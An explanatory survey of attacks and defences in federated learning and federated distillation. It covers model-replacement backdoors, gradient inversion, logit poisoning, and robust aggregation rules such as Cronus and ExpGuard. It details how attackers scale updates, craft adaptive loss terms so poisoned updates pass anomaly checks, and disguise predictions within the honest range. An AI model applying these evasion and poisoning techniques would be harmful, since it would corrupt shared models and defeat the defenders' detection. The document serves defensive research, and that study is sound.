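# Knowledge distillation and explainable AI as security tools in federated learning

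## What are federated learning, distillation and explanation methods?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without any party handing its data over. The parties, called clients, can be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), motivated by the photos and typed text on people's phones. Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk, according to *HYDRA-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2024).

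Leaving the data with the clients creates two security problems. The server cannot inspect the data behind a contribution, so a client can corrupt the shared model without revealing how. The contributions also carry traces of the data, so whoever runs the server can try to recover it. To address these problems, researchers have turned to two techniques developed for other purposes. Knowledge distillation trains one model to imitate the predictions of another. Explanation methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, so a defender can see what a model relies on.

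### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure, federated averaging or FedAvg, dates from the same 2016 paper. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model weights $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ makes several passes of gradient descent over its own $n_k$ examples, which turns $w_t$ into a local model $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends that model back. The server then takes a weighted average over the set $S_t$ of chosen clients:

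$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

If one hospital has 300 scans and another has 100, the first hospital's weights count for three quarters of the average. The average becomes the starting point of the next round.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not obviously produce a useful model, so McMahan and colleagues tested it on pairs of digit-recognition networks, training the two networks in each pair on separate sets of 600 images. The average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same random weights, but it was a bad model when they had started from different ones. This is why the server sends every client the same weights at the start of each round. Averaging also requires every client to use the same architecture, a restriction that later led some researchers to turn to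 distillation.

Clients' data usually differ in distribution, a condition called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). If one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, their local models drift apart and the averaged model is less accurate. Researchers simulate this by dividing a benchmark dataset among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets the skew. At $\alpha = 100$ the clients' data are similar, while at $\alpha = 0.1$, a common test setting, many clients hold examples from only a few classes. Skew also affects security. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) points out that a defence that looks for outliers may struggle to tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data.

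### Malicious clients

A client in FedAvg has more power than someone who can only add bad examples to a dataset. According to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), an attacker who compromises a participant controls its local data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, and can change its local training from round to round. The attacker does not control how the server combines the contributions or what the honest clients do.

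Averaging dilutes a bad contribution, but an attacker can compensate by scaling it up. If ten clients count equally and one of them wants to shift the average by $d$, it submits a shift of $10d$. The "model replacement" attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues uses this direct influence over the weights. A single attacker, selected in a single round, brought the joint model to 100% accuracy on the attacker's hidden task. In a word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough for 50% accuracy on the hidden task. An attacker who could tamper only with training data needed 400 to reach the same accuracy.

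Poisoning means corrupting training data, weights or predictions to damage or steer the shared model. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. The term comes from a problem in distributed computing in which generals must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors.

Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars so that the model labels them "bird". The model then makes the same error on any picture of a green car with that mark. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as a racing stripe, in which case the attacker doesn't need to alter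 the image when the model is in use.

Measuring a backdoor requires two numbers, because either one alone can mislead. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) studies a setting in which the parties hold different features of the same people. In its experiments, when the attack was too strong, the backdoor worked but the main task failed, which an operator would probably notice. Evaluating a defence also requires both numbers, since a defence that reduces the attack success rate to zero by ruining the model is of little use.

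### Curious and malicious servers

The other possible adversary is the server. A semi-honest server (many papers write "honest-but-curious") follows the protocol but tries to learn private information from what it receives. A malicious server also departs from the protocol. It might, for example, alter the clients' model parameters or change the model's architecture, according to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks. Defences are often designed only for a semi-honest server. The schemes in *No Vandalism* (2024) and *VFEFL* (2025), for instance, both allow for malicious clients but assume that the server is semi-honest.

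Model weights and gradients can reveal the data used in training. McMahan and colleagues gave a simple example in a footnote. If a model takes word counts as input and the client sends the full gradient (the direction in which each weight should change), the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user typed. Larger networks do not reveal data so directly, but a curious server can attempt gradient inversion. It starts with a random image, computes the gradient that image would produce, and adjusts the image to make its gradient match the one the client sent. If this succeeds, the server has reconstructed a training example.

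Membership inference only tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. That can still be damaging, since membership in a hospital's cancer dataset is itself medical information. A passive attacker only observes the updates, while *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) classifies an attacker as active if it tampers with the shared model to learn about other participants' data. Clients can attempt such attacks too, because they receive the shared model in every round they join. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server see only the clients' combined contribution. This limits what a curious server can learn, but it also stops an honest server from checking any one client.

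### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, compressed a large model, or a group of models, into a small one that takes less computation to run. They trained the small model (the student) on the probabilities that the large model (the teacher) gives to every class. The ratios between these probabilities hold much of what the teacher has learned about how classes resemble one another. For example, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot.

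The difficulty is that a confident teacher gives the wrong classes probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened the probabilities with a temperature $T$. A classifier first produces a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

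For three classes with logits (4, 2, 0), the probabilities are about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) at $T = 1$ and (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) at $T = 4$. The higher temperature keeps the classes in the same order but gives the student a usable signal about the second and third.

The usual measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

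$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. (Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from this only by a term that the student cannot affect, so training proceeds identically.) Where the correct labels $y$ are available, the student can learn from both sources at once. The combined loss, as Mora, Tenison and colleagues, in *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, write it, is in essence

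$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q^{(1)}) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big).$$

CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the labels, $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and the superscripts give the temperature. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that softer probabilities produce. If the student in the example above has logits (2, 2, 0), its KL divergence from the teacher is about 0.35 at $T = 1$ but only 0.03 at $T = 4$. Multiplying the second value by $T^2 = 16$ gives about 0.50, so raising the temperature does not make the distillation term negligible.

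In one of the 2015 experiments, the researchers removed every image of the digit 3 from the data they used for distillation. After they corrected the student's bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had never seen one in training. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. A defender who uses distillation to remove a teacher's unwanted behaviour therefore has to consider that the behaviour might also pass to the student through predictions on unrelated inputs.

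### Where the distillation takes place

Hinton and colleagues had in mind a single organisation that holds the teacher, the student and the data. In federated learning, different parties hold these, and each party's exposure depends on who sends what to whom.

In one arrangement the clients exchange predictions and never send weights. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, designed such a system for hospitals and businesses that want to keep their own architectures and may not wish to reveal them. It relies on a public dataset, meaning inputs that everyone can access. Each client first trains its model on the public data and then on its private data. A round of collaboration then has five steps:

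1. Each client computes its class scores on the public inputs and sends them to the server.
2. The server averages the scores into a consensus.
3. The clients download the consensus.
4. Each client trains its model to match the consensus on the public inputs.
5. Each client trains for a few more passes on its own private data.

With ten clients, each using a different network, FedMD raised test accuracy by 20% on average over what the clients achieved without collaborating. Its messages are also small. Li and Wang used 5,000 public examples per round, so a message for a ten-class problem contains 50,000 numbers, whereas one of the image networks in the original FedAvg experiments had 1,663,370 weights. *Federated Distillation* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2024) lists less communication and better data privacy as the main benefits of exchanging logits.

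Federated distillation, in which clients exchange predictions, changes both threats. A curious server no longer receives weights or gradients, and a malicious client can influence the others only through the scores it reports on the public inputs, though it can still falsify them. The format of the scores also matters, because raw logits, which FedMD averages, have no upper limit, while probabilities cannot exceed 1.

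The server can also perform distillation after the clients have sent their weights as usual. Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020) proposed this method, called FedDF, in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*. The server first averages the weights, as in FedAvg. It then runs every received model on a batch of unlabelled or artificially generated inputs, averages their logits, and trains the averaged model to match those logits, with the KL divergence as the loss. The inputs need not come from the task itself; to train classifiers for the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, the researchers distilled on images from CIFAR-100, a related benchmark with different classes. In one strongly non-IID setting ($\alpha = 0.1$, with 40% of 20 clients active per round), FedDF reached 75% accuracy in about 39 rounds, compared with about 325 for FedAvg.

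The "robust" in that paper's title means robust to differences in data and architecture, not to attackers. As in FedAvg, the server holds each client's weights, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may leak private data. A malicious client can influence the student through its weights, which enter the average from which the student starts, and through its logits, which enter the target that the student learns to match. But the method also gives a defender an extra training stage, which the server controls and runs on data the clients did not choose.

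The remaining arrangement puts distillation inside each client's local training, with the global model as the teacher. In FedGKD, from Yao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Local-Global Knowledge Distillation in Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, client $k$ minimises

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \mathrm{KL}\big(h(w_t, x_{ki}) \,\|\, h(w, x_{ki})\big),$$

where $F_k$ is the ordinary loss on the client's data, $h(w, x)$ stands for the predictions of a model with weights $w$ on input $x$, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the client holds to the global model $w_t$. The second term discourages drift, and it needs no public dataset because it uses the client's own inputs.

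On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.1$, Yao and colleagues report 66% accuracy for the global model after 100 rounds, against 40% for FedAvg. A good part of that gap may reflect how the baseline was set up, because FedAvg reached between 62% and 68% in the FedDF experiments, which used the same type of network, number of clients and $\alpha$.

Local distillation does not change what the server receives, because clients still upload weights. It also makes local training depend on the teacher. If an attacker has already poisoned the global model, the KL term pulls honest clients' models towards it. This danger led Khan and colleagues to study these methods under attack.

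Readers can therefore infer little about a method's privacy from the word "distillation". Of the 32 methods that Mora and colleagues compare, 22 have clients upload their weights. In two others, clients send intermediate features and the labels of local data along with the logits, which may be no safer than uploading weights. FedMD, FedDF and FedGKD are older designs that were tested on small benchmarks, but their arrangements recur throughout the later work.

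### How attributions work

An attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The features might be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a medical record. Some models, such as a small linear regression, need no separate attribution method because their weights can be read directly. Neural networks do need one, and researchers in this field often use four.

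- SHAP (2017) borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It adds features to the input in every possible order, records how much the prediction changes when each feature arrives, and averages those changes; because the number of orders explodes, practical versions sample or approximate.
- Grad-CAM (2016) is for image networks. It measures how strongly the score of a class responds to each feature map in a late convolutional layer, uses these sensitivities to weight the maps, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap over the image.
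- Layer-wise relevance propagation (2015) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score lies on the input features.
- Local linear explanations, of which LIME (2016) is the best known, make many slightly altered copies of one input and collect the model's predictions on them. A simple linear model fitted to those predictions, with the closest copies counting most, supplies the scores.

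A small example shows how SHAP calculates attributions. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.1 with no information, 0.5 with only the applicant's debts, 0.3 with only their age, and 0.9 with both. Debts raise the score by 0.4 if they are added first and 0.6 if they are added second, so their attribution is the average, 0.5. Age raises it by 0.2 or 0.4, so its attribution is 0.3. The two attributions sum to 0.8, the difference between the score with both inputs and the score with neither.

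The explanation methods differ in the access they need. SHAP in its general form and local linear explanations need only to query a model with chosen inputs, while Grad-CAM and relevance propagation need access to its internals. A FedAvg server has the clients' weights, unless secure aggregation hides them, so it can run any of the four methods. A FedMD server receives only scores on a fixed set of public inputs, so it cannot run any of them on a client's model without the client's cooperation.

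*Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies that combine the two fields, from a search that ran to April 2023. Several of the studies used explanations to protect training from faulty or malicious clients. Only one measured how federated training itself changes a model's explanations. This gap is a problem for anyone who wants to treat an unusual explanation as a sign of attack, because it is unclear how much explanations vary among honest clients.

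### Attackers who know the defence

A claim that a defence works is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. For example, a server that rejects any update larger than some threshold stops a client who multiplies a malicious shift by ten, but not one who knows the threshold and spreads the same shift over many rounds, keeping each update just below it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

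Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave an early example, which they called constrain-and-scale. The attacker adds a term to the training loss that measures how anomalous the malicious model would look to the server's detector, so training searches for weights that contain the backdoor and also pass the check. Attackers can use the same method against other defences if they can express the check, or an approximation of it, as a loss. Against a defence that inspects heatmaps, for example, the extra term could reward heatmaps that look normal.

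*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls attackers "dynamic" if they can change tactics during training. This ability is separate from knowledge of the defence. A dynamic attacker may know nothing about the defence, and an attacker who knows it in full may need only one well-planned update. The survey also distinguishes attackers by whether they can inspect the model's parameters, whether they collude, and how often they take part. That frequency depends heavily on the setting. A compromised phone among hundreds of millions may never be selected twice, while a compromised hospital in a group of five can attack in every round.

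## Does sharing predictions instead of weights limit a malicious client?

A client that sends class probabilities can do much less damage than one that sends weights. While attackers are a small minority, they barely lower the shared model's accuracy, even if the server simply averages the predictions. When attackers make up nearly half of the clients, plain averaging fails badly, and more robust aggregation rules work only partly.

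Most of the evidence comes from *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024), which studies a simple form of federated distillation called FedDistill. In each round, the server sends its model's weights to the clients, which train the model on their private data. Each client then returns its class probabilities for every input in an unlabelled public dataset, not its updated weights. The server averages the probabilities for each input and trains its own model to match them.

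### Why weights give an attacker more room

In FedAvg with $N$ equally weighted clients, a single attacker can choose the average outright. To make it equal any model $\tilde{w}$, client $j$ submits

$$w_j = N\tilde{w} - \sum_{i \neq j} w_i.$$

The sum cancels the other clients' contributions, and the factor $N$ undoes the averaging. The model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues works the same way but uses an estimate in place of the other clients' weights.

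FedDistill limits a malicious client in two ways. Clients send probability vectors, whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, so an attacker cannot submit a huge value to outweigh everyone else. Any two points in the probability simplex, the set of all such vectors, are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart. The attacker also influences the server's weights only indirectly, by changing the targets on which the server trains.

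Roux and colleagues first compared the two methods under crude attacks on CINIC-10, a ten-class image benchmark. FedAvg collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise in place of their weights. FedDistill lost only a little accuracy when 45% of the clients colluded to send the same random label for each public image. These attacks are not equivalent, and neither method had any defence, so the comparison mainly confirms that averaging weights offers no protection. The result also doesn't extend to every distillation method. In FedDF, for instance, an attacker can still use weights as well as predictions.

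### How far the attackers can push the server's training

Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of Byzantine clients. For one public input, let $\bar{Y}_H$ be the average prediction of the honest clients and $\bar{Y}_B$ the average prediction of the Byzantine ones. The server trains on

$$\bar{Y} = (1-\alpha)\bar{Y}_H + \alpha\bar{Y}_B,$$

which differs from the honest target by $\alpha(\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_H)$. With the usual loss functions, the gradient changes linearly with the target. For cross-entropy with a softmax output, for instance, the gradient with respect to the logits is just the model's prediction minus the target, and the chain rule then multiplies this difference by a matrix that describes how the logits respond to the weights. It follows that

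$$\big\|\nabla_w L(w,\bar{Y}_H) - \nabla_w L(w,\bar{Y})\big\| \;\le\; C\alpha\,\big\|\bar{Y}_H-\bar{Y}_B\big\| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,C\alpha.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the model's weights and the public inputs, but not on anything the attackers send. If training on the poisoned targets converges to a point where the training gradient is zero, the gradient of the honest objective there is at most $\sqrt{2}\,C\alpha$. FedAvg has no such limit, because one client can make the error arbitrarily large.

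This bound applies to gradients and does not guarantee accuracy. $C$ could be large for a deep network, and Roux and colleagues do not estimate it. A small gradient also doesn't imply a good model, because a neural network's loss has many flat regions. The bound also takes the honest clients' predictions as given, but those clients start each round from a server model that earlier attacks may have damaged. In the experiments, the server limited this carry-over by training a new model from scratch in every round. The researchers did this for a different reason: they could not reach high accuracy otherwise, probably because the clients' inaccurate early predictions did lasting harm.

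An example shows how much an attacker can do within the bound. Suppose that 9 of 20 clients are Byzantine, so $\alpha = 0.45$, and that the honest clients' average for some image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The attackers all put their full probability on the third class, which the honest clients think least likely. The server's target becomes

$$0.55 \times (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) + 0.45 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0.33,\ 0.165,\ 0.505),$$

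and the least likely class now leads. The correct label would have survived only if the honest clients had put the first class ahead of the third by more than $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82. With two attackers among the 20 the required gap is only about 0.11, which most images meet easily.

### Attacks designed for predictions

Roux and colleagues designed a loss maximisation attack for FedDistill. The attackers choose the prediction that makes the server's target as bad as possible under the server's own loss function. For both cross-entropy and squared error, the best choice is to put all probability on the class to which the honest clients assign the lowest probability.

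Roux and colleagues' class-prior attack uses the similarity between classes to choose false labels. The attackers run a trained classifier on the public inputs and calculate how the probabilities of different classes vary together, which gives a table of similarities. For each image, they vote for the class least similar to the one honest clients favour, so they might vote "car" for every picture of a dog. The researchers used a ready-made pretrained classifier, but they acknowledge that a real attacker might not have one and treat the results as an upper limit on the attack's strength. An attacker could instead use the server's model from earlier rounds.

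With all 20 clients honest, FedDistill reached 80.2% accuracy on CINIC-10. With nine Byzantine clients and plain averaging, accuracy was 76.9% under random labels, 54.6% under loss maximisation and 45.9% under the class-prior attack. Random labels probably do much less damage because their errors cancel out. Over many pictures of dogs, they spread the attackers' 45% share evenly across ten classes, about 4.5% each, so the student still learns that "dog" is the best answer. The class-prior attack puts the whole 45% on one wrong class every time, which the student can learn. It also does more harm in the early rounds than loss maximisation, which depends on the honest clients' rankings, and these are still unreliable then.

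### Replacing the average

The obvious response is to aggregate the predictions in a way that a minority of clients cannot steer. *Cronus*, by Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), was an early system of this kind. It uses predictions instead of weights partly because robust averaging gets harder as vectors get longer. If an attacker shifts every entry of a vector by 0.01, which is too little to stand out in any one entry, a prediction over ten classes moves by a distance of about 0.03. A model with 1,663,370 weights, such as the one from the original FedAvg experiments, moves by about 13. Chang and colleagues list error limits for the standard robust rules on weights that grow with the square root of the number of entries. The limit for their own rule doesn't depend on the number of entries, but the number of clients needed to reach it does. For a CIFAR-10 model, they calculated that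 sharing weights would require about a million times as many clients as sharing predictions.

Cronus handles each public input separately:

1. The server computes the mean of the clients' predictions and finds the direction in which they vary most.
2. It measures how far each prediction lies from the mean in that direction and discards the farthest ones.
3. It repeats the process on what remains, then averages the survivors.

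The reasoning is that attackers who shift the mean in some direction must also increase the variance in that direction. Chang and colleagues tested Cronus with almost as many malicious clients as honest ones (15 and 16 on CIFAR-10), and accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points. Each robust aggregation rule they tried on weights failed against at least one attack. However, none of the four attacks was designed specifically for predictions. Three start from the average of the honest clients' updates, which in Cronus are predictions, but then add a generic shift instead of looking for the class that would do the most harm.

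Cronus was also less accurate than FedAvg when nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10, it reached 80.1%, compared with 88.4% for FedAvg and 66.8% for clients training alone. Most of the loss relative to FedAvg probably comes from exchanging predictions rather than from Cronus's filter, because in the FedDistill experiments the filter did not reduce accuracy on CINIC-10 compared with plain averaging of predictions.

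A simpler alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions. Taking the median of each class separately would be simpler still, but the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. For the predictions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1), it gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which sums to 0.9.

Both Cronus and the geometric median forget each client's behaviour as soon as they move to the next input. Roux and colleagues therefore proposed ExpGuard, which keeps a record. For every public input, the server finds the direction of greatest variance, as in Cronus, and measures each client's distance from the mean along it. It adds up a client's distances over the whole public dataset to get an outlier score $\sigma_i$, and then updates that client's weight in the average:

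$$p_i \leftarrow p_i\, e^{-\sigma_i}.$$

The weights carry over from round to round, so small differences compound. If one client's score exceeds another's by 1 in each of ten rounds, its weight ends up at about 0.005% of the other's. To influence the model, an attacker has to deviate on many inputs, which raises its score.

The four methods reached the following accuracies on CINIC-10 when nine of the 20 clients were Byzantine. The last two rows are for the disguised attacks described below.

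| Attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all clients honest) | 80.2% | 81.1% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Random labels | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Loss maximisation | 54.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Class prior | 45.9% | 71.2% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| Disguised loss maximisation | 75.3% | 68.7% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Disguised class prior | 74.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 72.9% |

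Against the undisguised attacks, ExpGuard recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. Cronus does much worse here than in its own paper, and the class-prior attack lowers its accuracy by over 14 points. The geometric median without filtering is more accurate than Cronus under all three undisguised attacks.

How well ExpGuard's weighting works depends on the aggregation method it is combined with. The figures above combine it with scores based on the direction of greatest variance. When Roux and colleagues combined it with plain averaging, the geometric median or Cronus instead, the class-prior attack on CINIC-10 left accuracy at 45.8%, 71.9% and 66.1%, almost the same as without the weighting. On CIFAR-10 they report 2.3% for the combination with Cronus, far below the 10% that random guessing would give. Their table repeats a column of figures across the two datasets, so this number may be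 an error. If it is correct, the compounding weights had probably come to favour the attackers, and a defence that carries weights over from earlier rounds can fail more completely than one without memory.

Predictions can also help a server choose among clients that still send weights. Robust rules compare the clients' individual weight vectors, but secure aggregation hides these vectors. In *LiBRA* (2026), each client also supplies a "fingerprint" of $C^2$ logits, where $C$ is the number of classes (100 logits for ten classes), and the server selects clients by comparing the fingerprints instead. In the experiments, this admitted malicious clients no more often overall than selection by full weight vectors. However, each client generates its own fingerprint, so the approach depends on the fingerprint matching the weights the client submits.

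### Attackers who stay within the honest range

The loss maximisation and class-prior attacks are designed to do maximum damage, not to avoid detection. Roux and colleagues also developed HIPS, a method for disguising them. It restricts the attackers to the convex hull of the honest predictions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For both attacks, the most harmful point in this set is always one of its corners, and every corner is an honest client's prediction. So for each public input, the attackers all submit a copy of whichever honest prediction would do the most harm. A server could look for exact duplicates, but a little added noise would presumably defeat that check.

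The idea adapts "A Little Is Enough", an earlier attack on FedAvg that makes small changes to many weights. The adapted attack's success against FedDistill points to a weakness in the argument that short prediction vectors limit a malicious client. A prediction for one image has only ten entries, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used 100,000 public images, so each client sent a million numbers per round. Small shifts in the predictions can add up across many images, much as small changes add up across weights.

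On CINIC-10, the disguised attacks reduced ExpGuard's accuracy to 73.3% and 72.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they reduced it to 49.3% and 46.4%, compared with 66.8% when all clients were honest.

Plain averaging does slightly better than ExpGuard against these attacks, with 75.3% accuracy on CINIC-10 compared with 74.2% for ExpGuard. The gap was wider on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing photos with unreliable labels, where the disguised class-prior attack reduced accuracy from 69.0% with all clients honest to 63.4% for averaging and 57.7% for ExpGuard. Roux and colleagues point out that the disguise weakens the attack itself, which helps a server that has no defence. Robust methods have the further drawback of reducing the influence of unusual clients, some of which are honest.

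This can happen in a two-class problem where 11 honest clients assign the correct class probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and nine attackers all copy the worst honest prediction, 0.4. The attackers lower the average from 0.69 to 0.56, which still favours the correct class. But the geometric median now lies between 0.4 and 0.5, because ten of the 20 predictions are 0.4, so it favours the wrong class or at best gives a tie. Scoring clients by their distance from the average doesn't identify the attackers either. Each attacker is 0.16 away, while the honest clients are 0.17 away on average, and the four most confident honest clients look more suspicious than any attacker.

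Plain averaging still isn't the safer choice, because attackers can choose whether to use the disguise and will leave it off against a server that averages. The worst result for averaging on CINIC-10 was 45.9%, compared with 72.9% for ExpGuard and about 66% for the geometric median and Cronus.

A malicious client that disguises its predictions as honest has more room to do harm when honest clients disagree more. That may explain the poor result on CIFAR-100, where dividing the training images among 20 clients leaves each with about 24 examples per class. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) gives a theorem that makes this dependence precise for a related problem, in which a server combines clients' predictions to answer queries and no training takes place. The paper first shows that a robust average can be arbitrarily close to the honest average and still give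 the wrong label. If the honest average is $(1/2,\ 1/2-\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$, for example, an estimate of $(1/2-\varepsilon,\ 1/2,\ \varepsilon)$ is only $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ away but picks the second class instead of the first.

The theorem covers the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each class before averaging. With $f$ corrupted clients out of $n$, the trimmed mean is certain to keep the label of the honest average if the gap between the top two classes is at least

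$$2\sigma_x\left(\frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f}+\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the clients' uncorrupted probabilities for the class on which they differ most. For two corrupted clients out of 20, the gap has to be about 2.6 times $\sigma_x$. For nine out of 20 it has to be about 35 times $\sigma_x$, and since no gap can exceed 1, the guarantee is empty unless honest clients agree to within about 0.03. The trimmed mean may still give the right label outside these conditions, but nothing in the theorem promises it.

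Dhasade and colleagues also trained a neural network to aggregate the clients' predictions. They exposed it to simulated attackers during training and trimmed the predictions when the system was in use. With 4 attackers among 17 clients, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 68.0%, compared with 47.4% for the same kind of network without these protections. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was smaller, from 46.0% to 51.4%. The method requires labelled examples from the clients' overall data distribution, which a server in federated learning may not have.

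### Raw logits remove the limit

The analysis so far applies when clients send probabilities. In FedMD and some other systems, clients send unbounded logits, which makes the scaling attack possible again. Suppose 19 honest clients report logits of (4, 2, 0) for an image. One attacker reverses them to (0, 2, 4), multiplies by 20 and sends (0, 40, 80). The average becomes (3.8, 3.9, 4.0), so a single client has changed the label to the class that the honest clients rated least likely. If all the clients had sent probabilities, the honest average would have been about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), and the attacker could have shifted it only to about (0.82, 0.11, 0.07).

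*Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) presents an attack built around this weakness. The attack is also meant to destroy the information logits carry about which classes are similar. Reversing every sign would not do this. For example, logits of (0.9, 0.8, −0.9, −0.8) would become (−0.9, −0.8, 0.9, 0.8), which promotes the wrong classes but still shows the first two as similar to each other, and likewise the last two.

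The attackers therefore prepare a reordering of the logits for each class in advance. They train a classifier on the public data, average its logits for the class, and sort the entries into high, middle and low groups. They then try up to 500 random swaps between the groups, keeping only those that mix the groups more thoroughly, and move the largest logit to the position of the smallest. During federated training, they apply the reordering to their own models' outputs and multiply the result by a constant greater than 1. Unlike in the attacks on FedDistill, the attackers don't need to see any honest client's predictions.

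Yu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against three systems: FedMD, FedDF, and DS-FL, which sharpens the averaged predictions before clients learn from them. With 30% of clients malicious, accuracy dropped substantially in all three, and it dropped more than when attackers flipped labels or added a large vector to the logits. The researchers limited that vector to the same range as their own scaled logits, so the comparison tests the choice of direction. A real attacker would have no reason to stay within that range if the server set no limits.

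The sharpening step protected DS-FL when 10% or 20% of the clients were malicious, but not when 30% were. FedDF resisted best. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to its use of softmax, but FedDF applies softmax after averaging, which is too late to limit any one client's influence. In the example above, the third class still has the highest probability after softmax is applied to the average (3.8, 3.9, 4.0). For softmax to limit each client's influence, the server would have to convert each client's logits into probabilities before combining them.

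Their countermeasure uses the direction of the logits instead. The server averages each client's logits for each class, groups the clients by similarity and treats the largest group as honest. It then weights every client by the cosine similarity between its logits and the centre of that group. With 30% malicious clients, this restored accuracy to near the level without attackers in all three systems. But cosine similarity ignores length, so a client whose logits deviate only moderately in direction could keep some weight and scale up its logits to compensate for the weight it lost. The researchers assume an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, but none of their attacks uses that knowledge.

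Two other attacks also show that a malicious client can do damage through shared predictions. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) describes an attack that alters the logits so that other clients' models become confident in wrong answers. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) extends this attack by also adjusting the confidence of the false predictions to make them seem plausible. The extended version reduced accuracy more than the first on CINIC-10, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

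### Where the results may not carry over

The FedDistill experiments used 20 clients, ten rounds and two random seeds, and covered only classification. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a price or a dose, has no simplex to confine its outputs, so its designers would have to set a limit themselves. On CIFAR-100, the public dataset consisted of the same images as the clients' private data, because the researchers found no separate one that worked well. All the attacks were untargeted, so the experiments did not test backdoors, which need to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs.

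The attackers have an advantage because they are assumed to see every honest prediction before they send their own. A server could prevent this by collecting predictions over private channels. That might not help much when clients have similar data, since nine compromised clients could train nine honest models and use their predictions to estimate those of the honest clients.

Dhasade and colleagues note that ExpGuard also needs to recognise each client from one round to the next, which their own setting doesn't allow. An attacker who can rejoin under a new identity would start again with a clean record. This is a bigger concern for an app that anyone can install than for a consortium of five hospitals.

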